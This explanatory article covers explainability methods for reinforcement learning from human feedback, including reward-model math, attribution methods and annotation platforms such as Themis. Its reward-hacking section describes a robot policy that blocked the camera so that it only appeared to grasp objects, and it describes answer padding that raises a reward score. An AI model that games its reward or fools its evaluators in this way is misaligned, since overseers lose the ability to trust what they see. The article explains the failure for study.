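# Explainability tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback

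## What is being explained when a reward is learned from preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI systems for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. People compare two behaviours, such as two written answers, and choose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each behaviour a numerical score. A second network, the policy, then learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. The policy may control a robot, play a video game or write text. The method became widely known through ChatGPT.

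Some explainability tools collect people's reasons for their choices. Others show people why a behaviour received its score, during training or once the reward model is finished.

### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, such as the points in a game. A robot learning to scramble an egg has no such score, and a simple formula invented for the task may well reward the wrong thing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates the idea of inferring the objective from preferences to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks and established the training loop that later work adopted.

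The loop starts with a policy that acts at random while a program records its behaviour. The program cuts segments one or two seconds long from the recordings and shows two of them to an annotator as video clips. The annotator picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. The program saves all other answers as preference labels and refits the reward model to the growing set. The policy trains against the reward model's current scores. As the policy changes, it produces behaviour that nobody has judged yet, and the program cuts new pairs from it. Training the policy, collecting labels and fitting the reward model all happen at the same time, so policy training doesn't pause while annotators compare clips.

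The method needs little human labour. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then took an average of three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. A run took between half an hour and five hours of their time. On simulated robot tasks, 700 labels brought the policy close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also used a simulated annotator, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels were usually a little less useful than the program's, and at worst about half as efficient. On one task, a walking robot called Ant, human labels produced better results, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. However, the human results come from a single run per task, while those for the simulated annotator are averages of three or five runs.

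Repeating the loop matters. In a test with simulated labels, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the game of Pong from those early clips, so the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

With language models the loop is much the same, except that the annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores each answer as a whole.

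### From choices to scores

The link between a choice and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise comparisons. For a control task, add up the rewards that the reward model gives to each step of segment A and call the total R(A). Do the same for segment B. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

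Chess ratings work similarly. The gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. For a single label it is

loss = −log P(the option that the annotator chose)

with the natural logarithm, and the training program adds up this quantity over all the labels. (When the annotator calls the clips equal, each option counts for half.)

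If segment A has a summed score of 2.0 and segment B has 1.0, the formula gives A a probability of about 0.73 and B about 0.27. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training makes a much larger adjustment, moving the two scores towards each other. Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers A's probability in this example to about 0.71. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based learning in control tasks, uses the same basic formula and loss.

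Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give exactly the same 0.73, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Christiano and colleagues had to rescale the rewards to an average of zero before training the policy on them, because the labels left their position open. (More generally, quite different rewards can fit the same preferences.)

### What the score leaves out

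A preference label records a choice but not the reason for it. Training fits the reward model to whatever the chosen options have in common, and the model then outputs a single number that doesn't show which features it depends on. For example, one answer to a question about the temperature at which water boils at sea level might be a single correct sentence, while another adds two paragraphs of friendly remarks about kettles. If the first scores 1.0 and the second 2.0, the reward model may be responding to thoroughness, tone or just the number of words, and the scores would be the same in each case.

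This matters mainly because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score. The result can be reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score but that the people who gave the preferences would not want. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the problem partly to features that usually accompany good behaviour but have no value in themselves.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case in which a robot arm was supposed to grasp objects and annotators judged it from a camera picture. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team added thick white lines to the picture, which helped the annotators judge depth. The trick would have worked even if the reward model had predicted the annotators' choices perfectly, because the annotators themselves were looking at a misleading picture.

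For language models, padding is an easy example to imagine. Annotators prefer fuller answers because they often contain more of what the annotators asked for, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy ends up adding irrelevant remarks to every answer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much quality a policy can lose. Its experiment trained a policy against a judge, a language model that reasons before giving its verdict, and tracked the policy on a separate rating scale. The policy's rating peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. By that point, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge, which had no special training for the job, was rated higher, at 542. The ratings don't identify the cause of the decline, so padding is only one possible explanation.

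### Where reward models are still in use

Some systems in 2026 have no separately trained reward model to explain. In mathematics and programming, a deterministic program can often check the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training with such checks as RLHF with a verification function in place of the reward model, in which a correct answer earns a positive reward and any other answer earns zero. The checker may be a unit test or a theorem prover (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Anyone who can read the checker's code can see how it assigns rewards, although the code may test for the wrong thing. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also does without a separate reward model, by training the policy directly on the preference labels.

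Reward models are still used for open-ended conversation, which is harder to check. *RRC* (2026) reports experiments comparing several of them, trained on about 40,000 labelled comparisons, with DPO on the same data. Some were generative reward models, which write out an assessment, while the older scalar kind returns only a number. *ConsistRM* (2026) lists interpretability among the main reasons for the interest in generative models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek drops scalar reward models altogether for tasks that are hard to verify. It uses rubrics (written lists of criteria) and has the policy network itself act as the judge, with what the company calls a minimal set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but warns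 that developers often document these practices only in part. It is therefore hard to tell from outside how much a given commercial model still depends on a reward model in the 2017 sense.

Robotics also still uses learned scores, and *RoboValue* (2026) is a recent benchmark for them. Scoring models in robotics may learn from demonstrations or other signals, whereas Christiano and colleagues used preference labels.

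### Four things to explain

Explainability research came late to RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed dozens of variations on the RLHF loop, called the existing work on explainability "quite sparse" and found that it consisted mostly of reward models in the form of decision trees. Part of the difficulty is that people who ask for an explanation of RLHF may want different things explained.

They may want to know about the policy's behaviour, such as why the Pong agent never tries to score. A good answer would mention both the reward model, whose scores the policy was trained on, and the limits of what the policy happened to explore.

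An annotator may have a question about the comparison itself: why these two clips, and what is the difference between them supposed to be? There is a definite answer in the 2017 system. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models side by side and chose the pairs on which the three disagreed most. The annotators saw two clips and no such information. (The selection rule was a crude one, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.)

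Another thing to explain is the score, which is the predicted approval of a human evaluator. OpenAI published recordings of Atari games with a bar beside the picture that rose and fell with this score. Viewers could see from the bar, for instance, that the agent had learned to value oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest. A bar like this shows when the score changes, but the viewer still has to guess what in the picture changed it.

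The last candidate is the preference data. A strange score may come from strange labels, and even careful annotators disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of instruction-following by Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in which annotators who had passed a screening procedure agreed with each other about 73% of the time. An explanation based on the preference data would identify which labels raised the score and perhaps who gave them.

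### Who explains to whom, and how

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes two-way communication, in which the person gives the agent feedback and the agent gives the person explanations. Feedback can also include reasons. The comparisons behind *RRC* came with written comments from people, which the experimenters used as rationales when they trained their generative reward models.

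When an explanation is given to people, it matters who receives it. An annotator sees it during training, has a few seconds to read it, and answers a question straight afterwards, so a misleading explanation can distort the labels. An auditor examines the finished reward model and has more time. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, have the auditor in mind. They want people to check a learned reward before it is deployed, and they make this easier by converting the reward into a simpler but equivalent one and then visualizing it. Recipients also differ in what they know. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of explanation methods, considers lay people, experts in the task and machine-learning specialists, and sets out separate explanation requirements for development, learning, evaluation and deployment.

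There are also several kinds of explanation, and the boiling-water answer with its score of 2.0 can illustrate each of them. An attribution divides the score among the parts of the input, for example 0.3 for the sentence with the temperature and 1.7 for the part about kettles. In control tasks, the parts may be moments in time. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a method by Zhang and Kashima (2023) that learns both the reward and how much each state in a long recording matters for the preference.

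An explanation by example would instead show comparisons from the training data that resemble this one, perhaps a dozen in which annotators chose the longer answer. For a counterfactual explanation, one would change the answer, here by deleting the kettles, and see how the score changes. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) applies the same approach to an agent's behaviour by changing the course of events.

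All of these leave the reward model unchanged and add a tool to explain it. The alternative is to build a reward model that people can read, such as a small decision tree that checks whether the temperature is right and whether the answer is longer than a hundred words. A reader can follow the path from the answer to the score without such a tool, as long as the tree stays small and people can understand its checks.

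### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it seems right to a person. People easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one.

Suppose a tool highlights the words "100 °C" in the padded answer as the main reason for its high score. The annotator finds this convincing because a good answer needs the correct temperature. An auditor then changes the figure to 90 °C, and the score stays at 2.0. When the auditor restores the figure and deletes the remarks about kettles, the score drops to 1.0. The highlighting was therefore plausible but unfaithful. A tool that reported "this model mostly counts words" would have been much more accurate, but the annotator might well have dismissed that explanation as a bug.

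The example is invented, but it is not unusual for a true explanation to look this odd. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which mark the parts of the input to which the output is most sensitive, to learned rewards. They found that the rewards often depended on accidental features of the environment, and that existing methods often responded to irrelevant changes in the reward. The first finding makes plausibility a poor guide where an audit is most needed, because a faithful account of a faulty reward model ought to look strange. The second means that the tool can't simply be trusted either, since a strange result may come from the reward model or from the method.

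Metz and colleagues describe a related tension between fidelity and comprehensibility. A complete printout of a network's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but useless to an annotator who has five seconds to read it. Someone has to simplify it, and every simplification leaves out part of what the model computes.

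## How is a tool that combines explanations with preference collection built?

An annotator who compares two clips in a few seconds can only use an explanation shown beside them. Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026) describe *Themis*, a software framework that can display explanations this way. Themis trains agents in video games and simulated robot tasks, not language models. One part runs the reinforcement learning and the reward model. The other turns the agent's behaviour into videos, adds explanations and collects people's choices through a website.

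### One pair of segments from start to finish

Suppose the agent is learning Pong. It starts with a short warm-up (3,000 steps in the published experiments) in which it earns reward only for reaching varied states. Themis records every step in the replay buffer, a store of past states, actions and rewards that the agent later learns from.

At set intervals the program cuts segments of equal length from the buffer and pairs them up. In the published experiments it used only the last 50 episodes and chose the pairs for which the predictions of three reward networks differed most, the same rule Christiano and colleagues used. Researchers can also choose pairs at random, pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least confidence, or pairs that cover the widest range of behaviour.

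An annotator usually couldn't make sense of the data in the buffer, so Themis turns it back into pictures. It opens a second copy of the game, sets it to the first state of the segment, and repeats the recorded actions while saving the frames. In a game with random elements, the same actions could lead to different states, so Themis instead sets the copy to each recorded state in turn.

If the researcher has switched explanations on, Themis generates them at this point, before anyone has judged the pair. In the sample videos, the two segments play side by side at the top, and the same segments play below them with a saliency map of the agent's network, shown as a heat map. The lower clips look blurry because the map lies over the reduced image the network receives as input.

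The program then uploads the video to cloud storage. A database records the identity of each clip and the choices people make. The researcher decides when to release the clips, how many answers one person may give and how often each pair appears. Annotators can replay the video as often as they like before choosing. The training system waits while people compare clips, whereas in the 2017 loop the policy kept training.

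After collecting the answers, Themis saves each pair of segments and its label as one entry in the preference buffer. It then trains three small networks on these entries, using the Bradley–Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss. It also rescores every step in the replay buffer, because the earlier scores came from an outdated reward model. An optional setting multiplies the scores by one constant and adds another, so that they match the scale of the game's own points.

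The agent learns from these scores with the soft actor-critic algorithm. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Themis trains two critics at once because a single one tends to overestimate the reward. "Soft" refers to a bonus for varying the actions. Soft actor-critic learns from old steps as well as new ones, so it can reuse the re-scored steps in the buffer.

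### Where the explanation attaches

A saliency method can attach to the actor to show which parts of a frame influenced the agent's action, or to the critic to show which parts influenced the estimate of future reward. Summary methods use the replay buffer and both networks to give a broader picture of the agent's behaviour. Themis can also accommodate methods that explain behaviour through the reward the agent receives, using either the reward model or the game's true reward.

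An annotator could easily confuse an explanation of the actor with an explanation of the reward model. A saliency map of the actor may show that the agent moved its paddle because of the ball, but it doesn't show why the reward model gave the segment a high score. The map could even distort the label if the annotator prefers a clip because the agent seems to focus on the right place, and overlooks that it played badly.

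Chouliaras and colleagues demonstrate explanations of the agent. Their list of main settings includes switches for explaining actions and state values (the critic's estimates), but none for explaining the reward model. They suggest a more detailed explanation of the reward model as future work.

Themis comes with three methods from Captum, an explanation library for the machine-learning software PyTorch. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP are attribution methods, while TracInCP traces an output back to training examples.

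### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how much an output changes when one input changes slightly. This can make it a misleading explanation. If a robot's reward rises with its speed up to a limit and then stays flat, the gradient at top speed is zero, even though the robot's whole reward came from its speed.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and moving in a straight line to the actual input. It adds up the gradients along the way. For a model F, an input x and a baseline b, the attribution to input number i is

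IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂x_i at the point b + t(x − b)] dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up exactly to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. This holds because, in each tiny step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each input's gradient times that input's movement. Adding up all the steps gives the total change in output, divided among the inputs.

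Adding 10 to all of a reward model's scores changes none of the attributions, because the method explains the difference between two scores. This is convenient, since the scores have no natural zero. For the same reason, the usual advice to pick a baseline where the output is close to zero means little here. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the actual frame gets an attribution of zero, even when it matters that nothing is there.

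### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, the players are the inputs. Start with all of them at their baseline values, switch them to their actual values one at a time, and note how much each one changes the output when it joins. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

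φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of inputs that doesn't contain input i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i.

The difficulty is the number of groups. Twenty inputs already make more than a million, and a game frame has thousands of pixels. Kernel SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gets around this by treating the problem as a regression. It runs the model on a sample of groups and fits a simple formula in which every input adds a fixed amount to the output. Each group counts in the fit with the weight

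w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The fitted amounts must also add up to the full difference between the input and the baseline. With these weights, a fit to all the groups gives exactly the Shapley values, and a fit to a sample gives an estimate.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, tested this regression on two decision trees, one with 10 inputs and one that used only 3 of its 100 inputs. The regression was much more accurate than averaging over a sample of orders. LIME, an older regression method, uses different weights, which divided the credit differently when inputs acted together.

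### Two answers for one score

Suppose a walking robot's reward is r = x1² · x2, where x1 is its speed and x2 is how upright it stands, both from 0 to 1. The robot is walking at full speed and perfectly upright, so r(1, 1) = 1. The baseline is a robot lying motionless on the floor, with r(0, 0) = 0. How much of the reward is due to speed?

For Integrated Gradients, both inputs equal t at every point on the line from the baseline. The gradient for speed is 2 · x1 · x2 = 2t², and the gradient for uprightness is x1² = t². Therefore

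speed: ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

uprightness: ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3

Speed alone gives 1² · 0 = 0, and uprightness alone gives 0² · 1 = 0. Together they give 1, so whichever input is added second adds the full 1. Each input is second in one of the two possible orders, so each has an average contribution, or Shapley value, of 1/2. Kernel SHAP gives the same result. Both single-input groups have a weight of 1/2, so the regression minimises ½φ1² + ½φ2² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 1, which gives φ1 = φ2 = 1/2.

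Both calculations are correct. The Shapley calculation uses r only with each input fully on or fully off, and since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the square makes no difference at those points. Integrated Gradients also uses the values in between, where the square does make a difference. If the reward were x1¹⁰ · x2, Integrated Gradients would assign 10/11 to speed and 1/11 to uprightness, while the Shapley values would still be 1/2 each.

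Mathematicians have tried to settle such disputes with axioms, which are properties that any good attribution should have. Axioms don't help much here because both methods are complete, give zero to an input that never affects the output, and depend only on what the model computes, not on how its network is built. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) confirms this last property for SHAP, though some other methods lack it. Integrated Gradients has been proved to be the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path from the baseline in advance.

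The choice of baseline can matter even more than the method. If the baseline is a robot standing upright but not moving, at (0, 1), both methods attribute the whole score to speed. An annotator who sees only a heat map can't tell which baseline it used, or that another sound method would have coloured it differently.

### What the experiments tested

Chouliaras and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games, Pong, MsPacman and Breakout, for 500,000 steps. Some agents trained on the game's true reward and others on a reward model, which learned from the labels of a simulated annotator that never made a mistake. The researchers compared the agents using the true reward.

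The agents with a reward model did about as well as the others or slightly better, with an upward trend in MsPacman and Breakout. Chouliaras and colleagues suggest that a learned reward gives feedback more regularly than the game's own points do. Performance in MsPacman also dropped sharply at times, always after the reward model had been retrained, perhaps because the agent needed time to adapt to the new scores. The results are percentage differences smoothed over many episodes, and the researchers don't report the number of repeated runs, so small advantages may well be due to chance.

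Turning on the explanations made the runs longer but didn't change these results, because the simulated annotator doesn't use the saliency maps. It picks the segment with the larger total true reward, so the labels are the same with or without explanations, and so is the reward model apart from random variation between runs. In the printed algorithm, Themis generates explanations only when a human is giving the labels. The code used in the experiments presumably differs, since the explanations did take up time.

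The experiment therefore shows that the explanation software doesn't disrupt training, but not whether people who see a saliency map give better labels, take longer, or are misled by a persuasive map. Testing this would require showing people the same pairs with and without the maps, but none of the published experiments uses human labels.

The tests of the website didn't involve people either. Scripted users logged in, watched videos and gave answers, with 500 users in one test and 1,000 in each of two others. They connected from Virginia and Oregon to an ordinary six-core server in the Dublin laboratory. Response times were longest in the first minute, as users logged in, and the median stayed below a tenth of a second at peak load. Chouliaras and colleagues estimate that renting a suitable cloud server would cost less than 20 US cents an hour. These results are useful for planning a large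 study, but the quality of the scripted answers was irrelevant to the tests.

### Two earlier platforms

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) is one of two older systems that also collect feedback for control tasks. It was built to study how the quality of feedback depends on its type, the task and the person giving it. People can rate an episode with a slider, drag several episodes into order, correct a single action, demonstrate the task or brush over the important parts of a picture. The program converts all of these into a common format for training reward models. It can collect feedback while an agent is learning, but Metz and colleagues prefer recorded episodes, which avoid the need to synchronize feedback collection with training.

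Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) put more effort into collecting data for *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 people without experience in reinforcement learning or robotics to compare segments from 30 tasks (32 according to the *Uni-RLHF* project page, 2024). Each annotator received a task description and five worked examples from the researchers, and the platform discarded labels from people who did too badly on test questions. In a trial on a driving task, these measures together brought agreement with expert labels to 98%. The platform can also train an agent while people give feedback. With 200 human answers, a simulated walker learned to do consecutive front flips.

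Yuan and colleagues' data give some idea of how well results with simulated annotators carry over to people. They trained agents on recorded Atari games with rewards learned from 2,000 pairs per game, labelled either by the crowd or by a program that used the true reward. In Breakout, agents averaged 33.5 with the crowd's labels, 3.0 with the program's labels and 79.9 when trained on the true reward. In Pong, the crowd's and program's labels led to nearly equal scores of 18.6 and 18.5. The crowd's labels led to higher scores in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap was smaller than the variation between the three runs. Yuan and colleagues suspect that people take a longer view, while the program only counts the points scored within a short segment. Results from simulated annotators could therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how well human labels would work. Themis's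 experiments also used Pong and Breakout, but with a different learning method.

| | Themis | RLHF-Blender | Uni-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Choice between two segments, with ties | Ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, highlighted features | Comparisons overall or by attribute, ratings, boxes around relevant objects, key moments |
| Environments | Atari, MuJoCo, Box2D, Minigrid, BabyAI | Atari, Minigrid/BabyAI, MuJoCo/MetaWorld, SafetyGym, driving | Atari, MuJoCo and other robot tasks, mazes, MiniGrid, driving |
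| Human data in the paper | None | None; user study still to come | Labels from about 100 paid annotators |
| Explanations for annotators | Three ready-made methods | Room for added displays | Not among the listed parts of the interface |

In Uni-RLHF, explanations go from the person to the agent. In its visual feedback mode, a detector draws boxes around all the objects in a frame, and the annotator removes the irrelevant ones to show the agent where to look.

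RLHF-Blender is more like Themis. Metz and colleagues designed its interface to let researchers add explanations as extra panels, and proposed studying how these explanations affect feedback quality and people's confidence and satisfaction. The RLHF-Blender guide *Setup and Configure Experiments* covers how researchers can choose which information participants see, but doesn't name any explanation method.

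### Was Themis the first?

Chouliaras and colleagues write that no publicly available framework had combined explanations with human feedback before. Their comparison table includes B-Pref, EXPAND (in which people give the agent visual explanations) and the system of Christiano and colleagues. Neither the table nor the reference list includes RLHF-Blender or Uni-RLHF.

The claim still holds in a narrow sense, since neither of those platforms appears to include a ready-made method for explaining the agent or the reward model to annotators. But the RLHF-Blender paper had already described the idea of a common platform for explanations and feedback three years earlier. Chouliaras and colleagues also say that the few existing platforms of this kind are hard to scale up or poorly equipped for experiments with real people. This seems to conflict with Uni-RLHF, which had already collected labels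 from paid crowdworkers.

Other tools have some of the same features. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a public dashboard, apparently by Kompatscher and colleagues, where people explore an agent's range of behaviour and give preferences. It is an earlier example of combining explanations with preference collection only if a visual overview counts as an explanation. For language models, reward-lens lets users examine a reward model's internal activations.

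Chouliaras and colleagues describe Themis as open source and link to a GitHub repository with a setup guide. RLHF-Blender is also free to use and modify, but it is less finished than the feature list in its documentation suggests. In November 2025 its repository still carried a warning that the software was in preview mode and might not run on every system. Its changelog has a single entry, for a pre-release version, and the section on training models in its *Getting Started* guide contains only the words "Coming soon".

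## Can explanations serve as a training signal?

Themis gives explanations to the annotator. Annotators can also supply explanations by saying why one segment is better, and the training program can then learn from the reason as well as the choice.

### What a reason adds to a choice

Suppose a reward model scores a segment by multiplying two features, A and B, by a weight each and adding the results. An annotator prefers a segment that is higher by 1 on both features. From this choice, we can infer only that the two weights probably add up to a positive number. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) all make the preferred segment score exactly 1 more than the other. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives the annotator's choice the same probability, 0.73, and the same loss, 0.31, under all three, so training on this comparison doesn't favor any of them over the others.

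The difference matters once the policy produces new behaviour. If a segment gains 1 on B but loses 1 on A, its score changes by −1 with the first weights, +1 with the second and −3 with the third. Adding "because of A" to the choice rules out (0, 1), which gives A no value. If the annotator also means that B made no difference, only (1, 0) remains. More choices could lead to the same conclusion, but not if A and B always occur together in the training data.

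### Marking what matters in a picture

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces EXPAND, a method in which people draw boxes around the relevant parts of a game screen. Unlike in the loop described so far, people judge single actions as good or bad, there is no reward model, and the agent also receives the game's own points. The agent learns a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward if it takes action a in state s.

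If the annotator calls an action good, the loss is the gap between the agent's highest-valued action and this one, so it is zero when the agent already prefers the good action. If the annotator calls the agent's favourite action bad, the loss is

Q(bad action) − (Q(second-best action) − 0.05)

which pushes the bad action's value below that of the runner-up. In a driving game, the agent might value accelerating at 1.3 and braking at 1.0. A "good" for braking then gives a loss of 0.3, and a "bad" for accelerating gives 0.35.

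The boxes come in as follows. The program makes five copies of the picture and blurs everything outside the boxes to a different degree in each. (The printed formula blurs the inside of the boxes instead, but the text and the sample pictures make the intention clear.) It then calculates the good-or-bad loss on the blurred copies as well as the original, and adds an invariance loss, the average difference between the agent's values for the original and for the copies:

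L = L_feedback + 0.1 × L_invariance

The agent thus learns to value its actions the same way whether or not it can see the background.

Most of the evidence comes from a simulated annotator, in which trained agents supplied the judgements and hand-written programs drew the boxes, for example around the ball and both paddles in Pong. Guan and colleagues ran each method five times on four Atari games and on Pixel-Taxi, a small grid world where a taxi has to pick up the right passenger. In Pong and Pixel-Taxi, the agent came close to optimal play with about 35% less experience, and correspondingly fewer labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than an agent that learned from good-or-bad labels alone. Blurring or cropping the whole picture didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which parts to leave sharp.

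Three graduate students tested the method on the driving game Enduro. In 30 minutes, they gave an average of 2,026 labels with boxes, 16% fewer than the 2,405 without boxes. The agents trained with boxes still did clearly better over three runs of each method. The boxes added little time because an object detector had already drawn them around the cars and lanes, and the students mostly had to remove the irrelevant ones. The program also applied each answer to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier. In a task where the detector can't recognise the important objects, people would have to draw many more boxes themselves.

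### Marking the moments that mattered

Like Christiano and colleagues, Karalus (2024) uses pairs of segments and a reward model in *Tell me why*. After choosing the better segment, the annotator marks the time steps in both segments that mattered to the choice. People can do this even when the robot's state is a list of sensor readings they wouldn't understand.

The method compares these marks with an explanation of the reward model. It uses SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several slightly altered copies of the input to make it more stable:

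S(x) = (1/N) × Σ ∇r(x + ε_i)

Here r is the reward model, ε_i is random noise and N is 16. For each time step, the program adds up the absolute values of the gradients for all the state and action inputs, which gives one saliency number per step. A sigmoid function converts this number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as a prediction of whether the annotator marked the step. If the saliency is 2.0, the prediction is 0.88, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.13 if the annotator did mark the step and 2.13 if not. The full loss is

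L = L_preference + 0.25 × L_annotation + 0.23 × L_sparsity

The last term penalises saliency everywhere, on the assumption that people usually consider only a few moments important.

One weakness is that a large gradient isn't quite what an annotator means by "important". The gradient is zero when the robot from the previous section runs at top speed. If an annotator marked that moment as important, the annotation loss would train the reward model to react to small changes in it, perhaps for no good reason.

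Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots, Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with 700 comparisons and ten runs per condition. The simulated annotator chose by the true reward. Its marks came from applying Integrated Gradients to an already trained policy, so they show what a competent agent's network responded to, which may differ from what made one segment better than the other. Average rewards during training were higher with the marks on all three robots, but only the Hopper result was conclusive. Both methods reached the same reward in the long run, so the marks at best made learning faster. No people took part, so the human time required is unknown. Karalus concedes that marking steps takes more mental effort than choosing alone, but expects people to need fewer comparisons.

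Guan and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. One of the methods they compared with EXPAND penalised the agent when its attention map differed from the annotator's boxes, and the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. They suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward. Karalus may have avoided this conflict by applying the penalty to the reward model, which learns from a fixed set of labels and doesn't have to earn reward.

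### Asking which features were better

A box or a marked moment shows where to look but not what the annotator liked there. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask about this directly. Their main example is a mushroom forager who compares two mushrooms by six features, such as colour, weight and smell. The forager says which mushroom is better, then which colour is better, which smell, and so on. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores for the separate features, and the loss is

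L = (1 − β) × L_pairs + β × L_features

Both parts use the Bradley–Terry formula. The first applies it to the scores of whole mushrooms and the second to the scores of single features. A β of 0.5 worked best.

The forager also explains in words which features mattered. The program assumes that the others didn't, swaps their values between the two mushrooms, and keeps the label. In the example with A and B, the annotator preferred (1, 1) to (0, 0) because of A. Swapping B produces a new pair in which (1, 0) beats (0, 1). A reward model with weights of (0, 1) gets this new pair wrong. The two pairs together also pull B's weight towards zero. If A's weight is 2, the total loss is 0.25 when B's weight is 0, but 0.36 when it is 1 or −1. If the mushrooms differ in six features, an annotator who names only one provides 31 extra labelled pairs in a single answer.

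In simulations, combining feature questions with swapping produced the most accurate rewards for a given number of comparisons, and plain choices produced the least accurate. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues also tried the method on a flight-booking task, using descriptions people had written for an earlier study, such as "american or delta prefered". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The combined method again needed fewer comparisons than plain choices.

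Thirty-six people recruited online then took part in a test, in three groups of 12. One group only chose mushrooms, another also compared the features, and the third did both and described the important features. Each person answered 30 questions. Reward models trained on their answers showed the same pattern as the simulations. The second group took longer than the first, but the third group didn't take significantly longer than the first or report significantly more frustration.

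This last result is odd, because the third group had to do everything the second did and write descriptions too. The groups were small, so the result may well be due to chance, and the study doesn't establish that writing descriptions adds no burden. The participants also worked from reward functions that the experimenters gave them, so their reasons came from a calculation they had learned for how tasty each mushroom was, rather than from their own preferences.

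### Reasons in words

Annotators can mark passages in a model's answers or write down their reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed four annotators pairs of long answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version formed a training pair with the version before it, with the newer one marked as preferred. Marking passages took little extra time (455 seconds per pair, against 419 for a plain choice) because most of the work was reading two difficult answers. Each comparison also produced about ten training pairs instead of one.

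CH-Wang and colleagues trained the language model directly on these pairs, without a reward model. Four people judged the results in 263 comparisons. The model trained on the rewrites reached an Elo score of 1634, and the one trained on plain choices reached 1465. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4 to 247 points. Training on only as many rewritten pairs as there were plain ones still gave 1620, so the gain didn't come from having more pairs. It may have come from the rewriting itself, rather than the human reasons, since the rewritten answers were often better than anything the model had produced at first. CH-Wang and colleagues haven't yet had the model rewrite its answers without the human reasons, which would show how much those reasons contributed.

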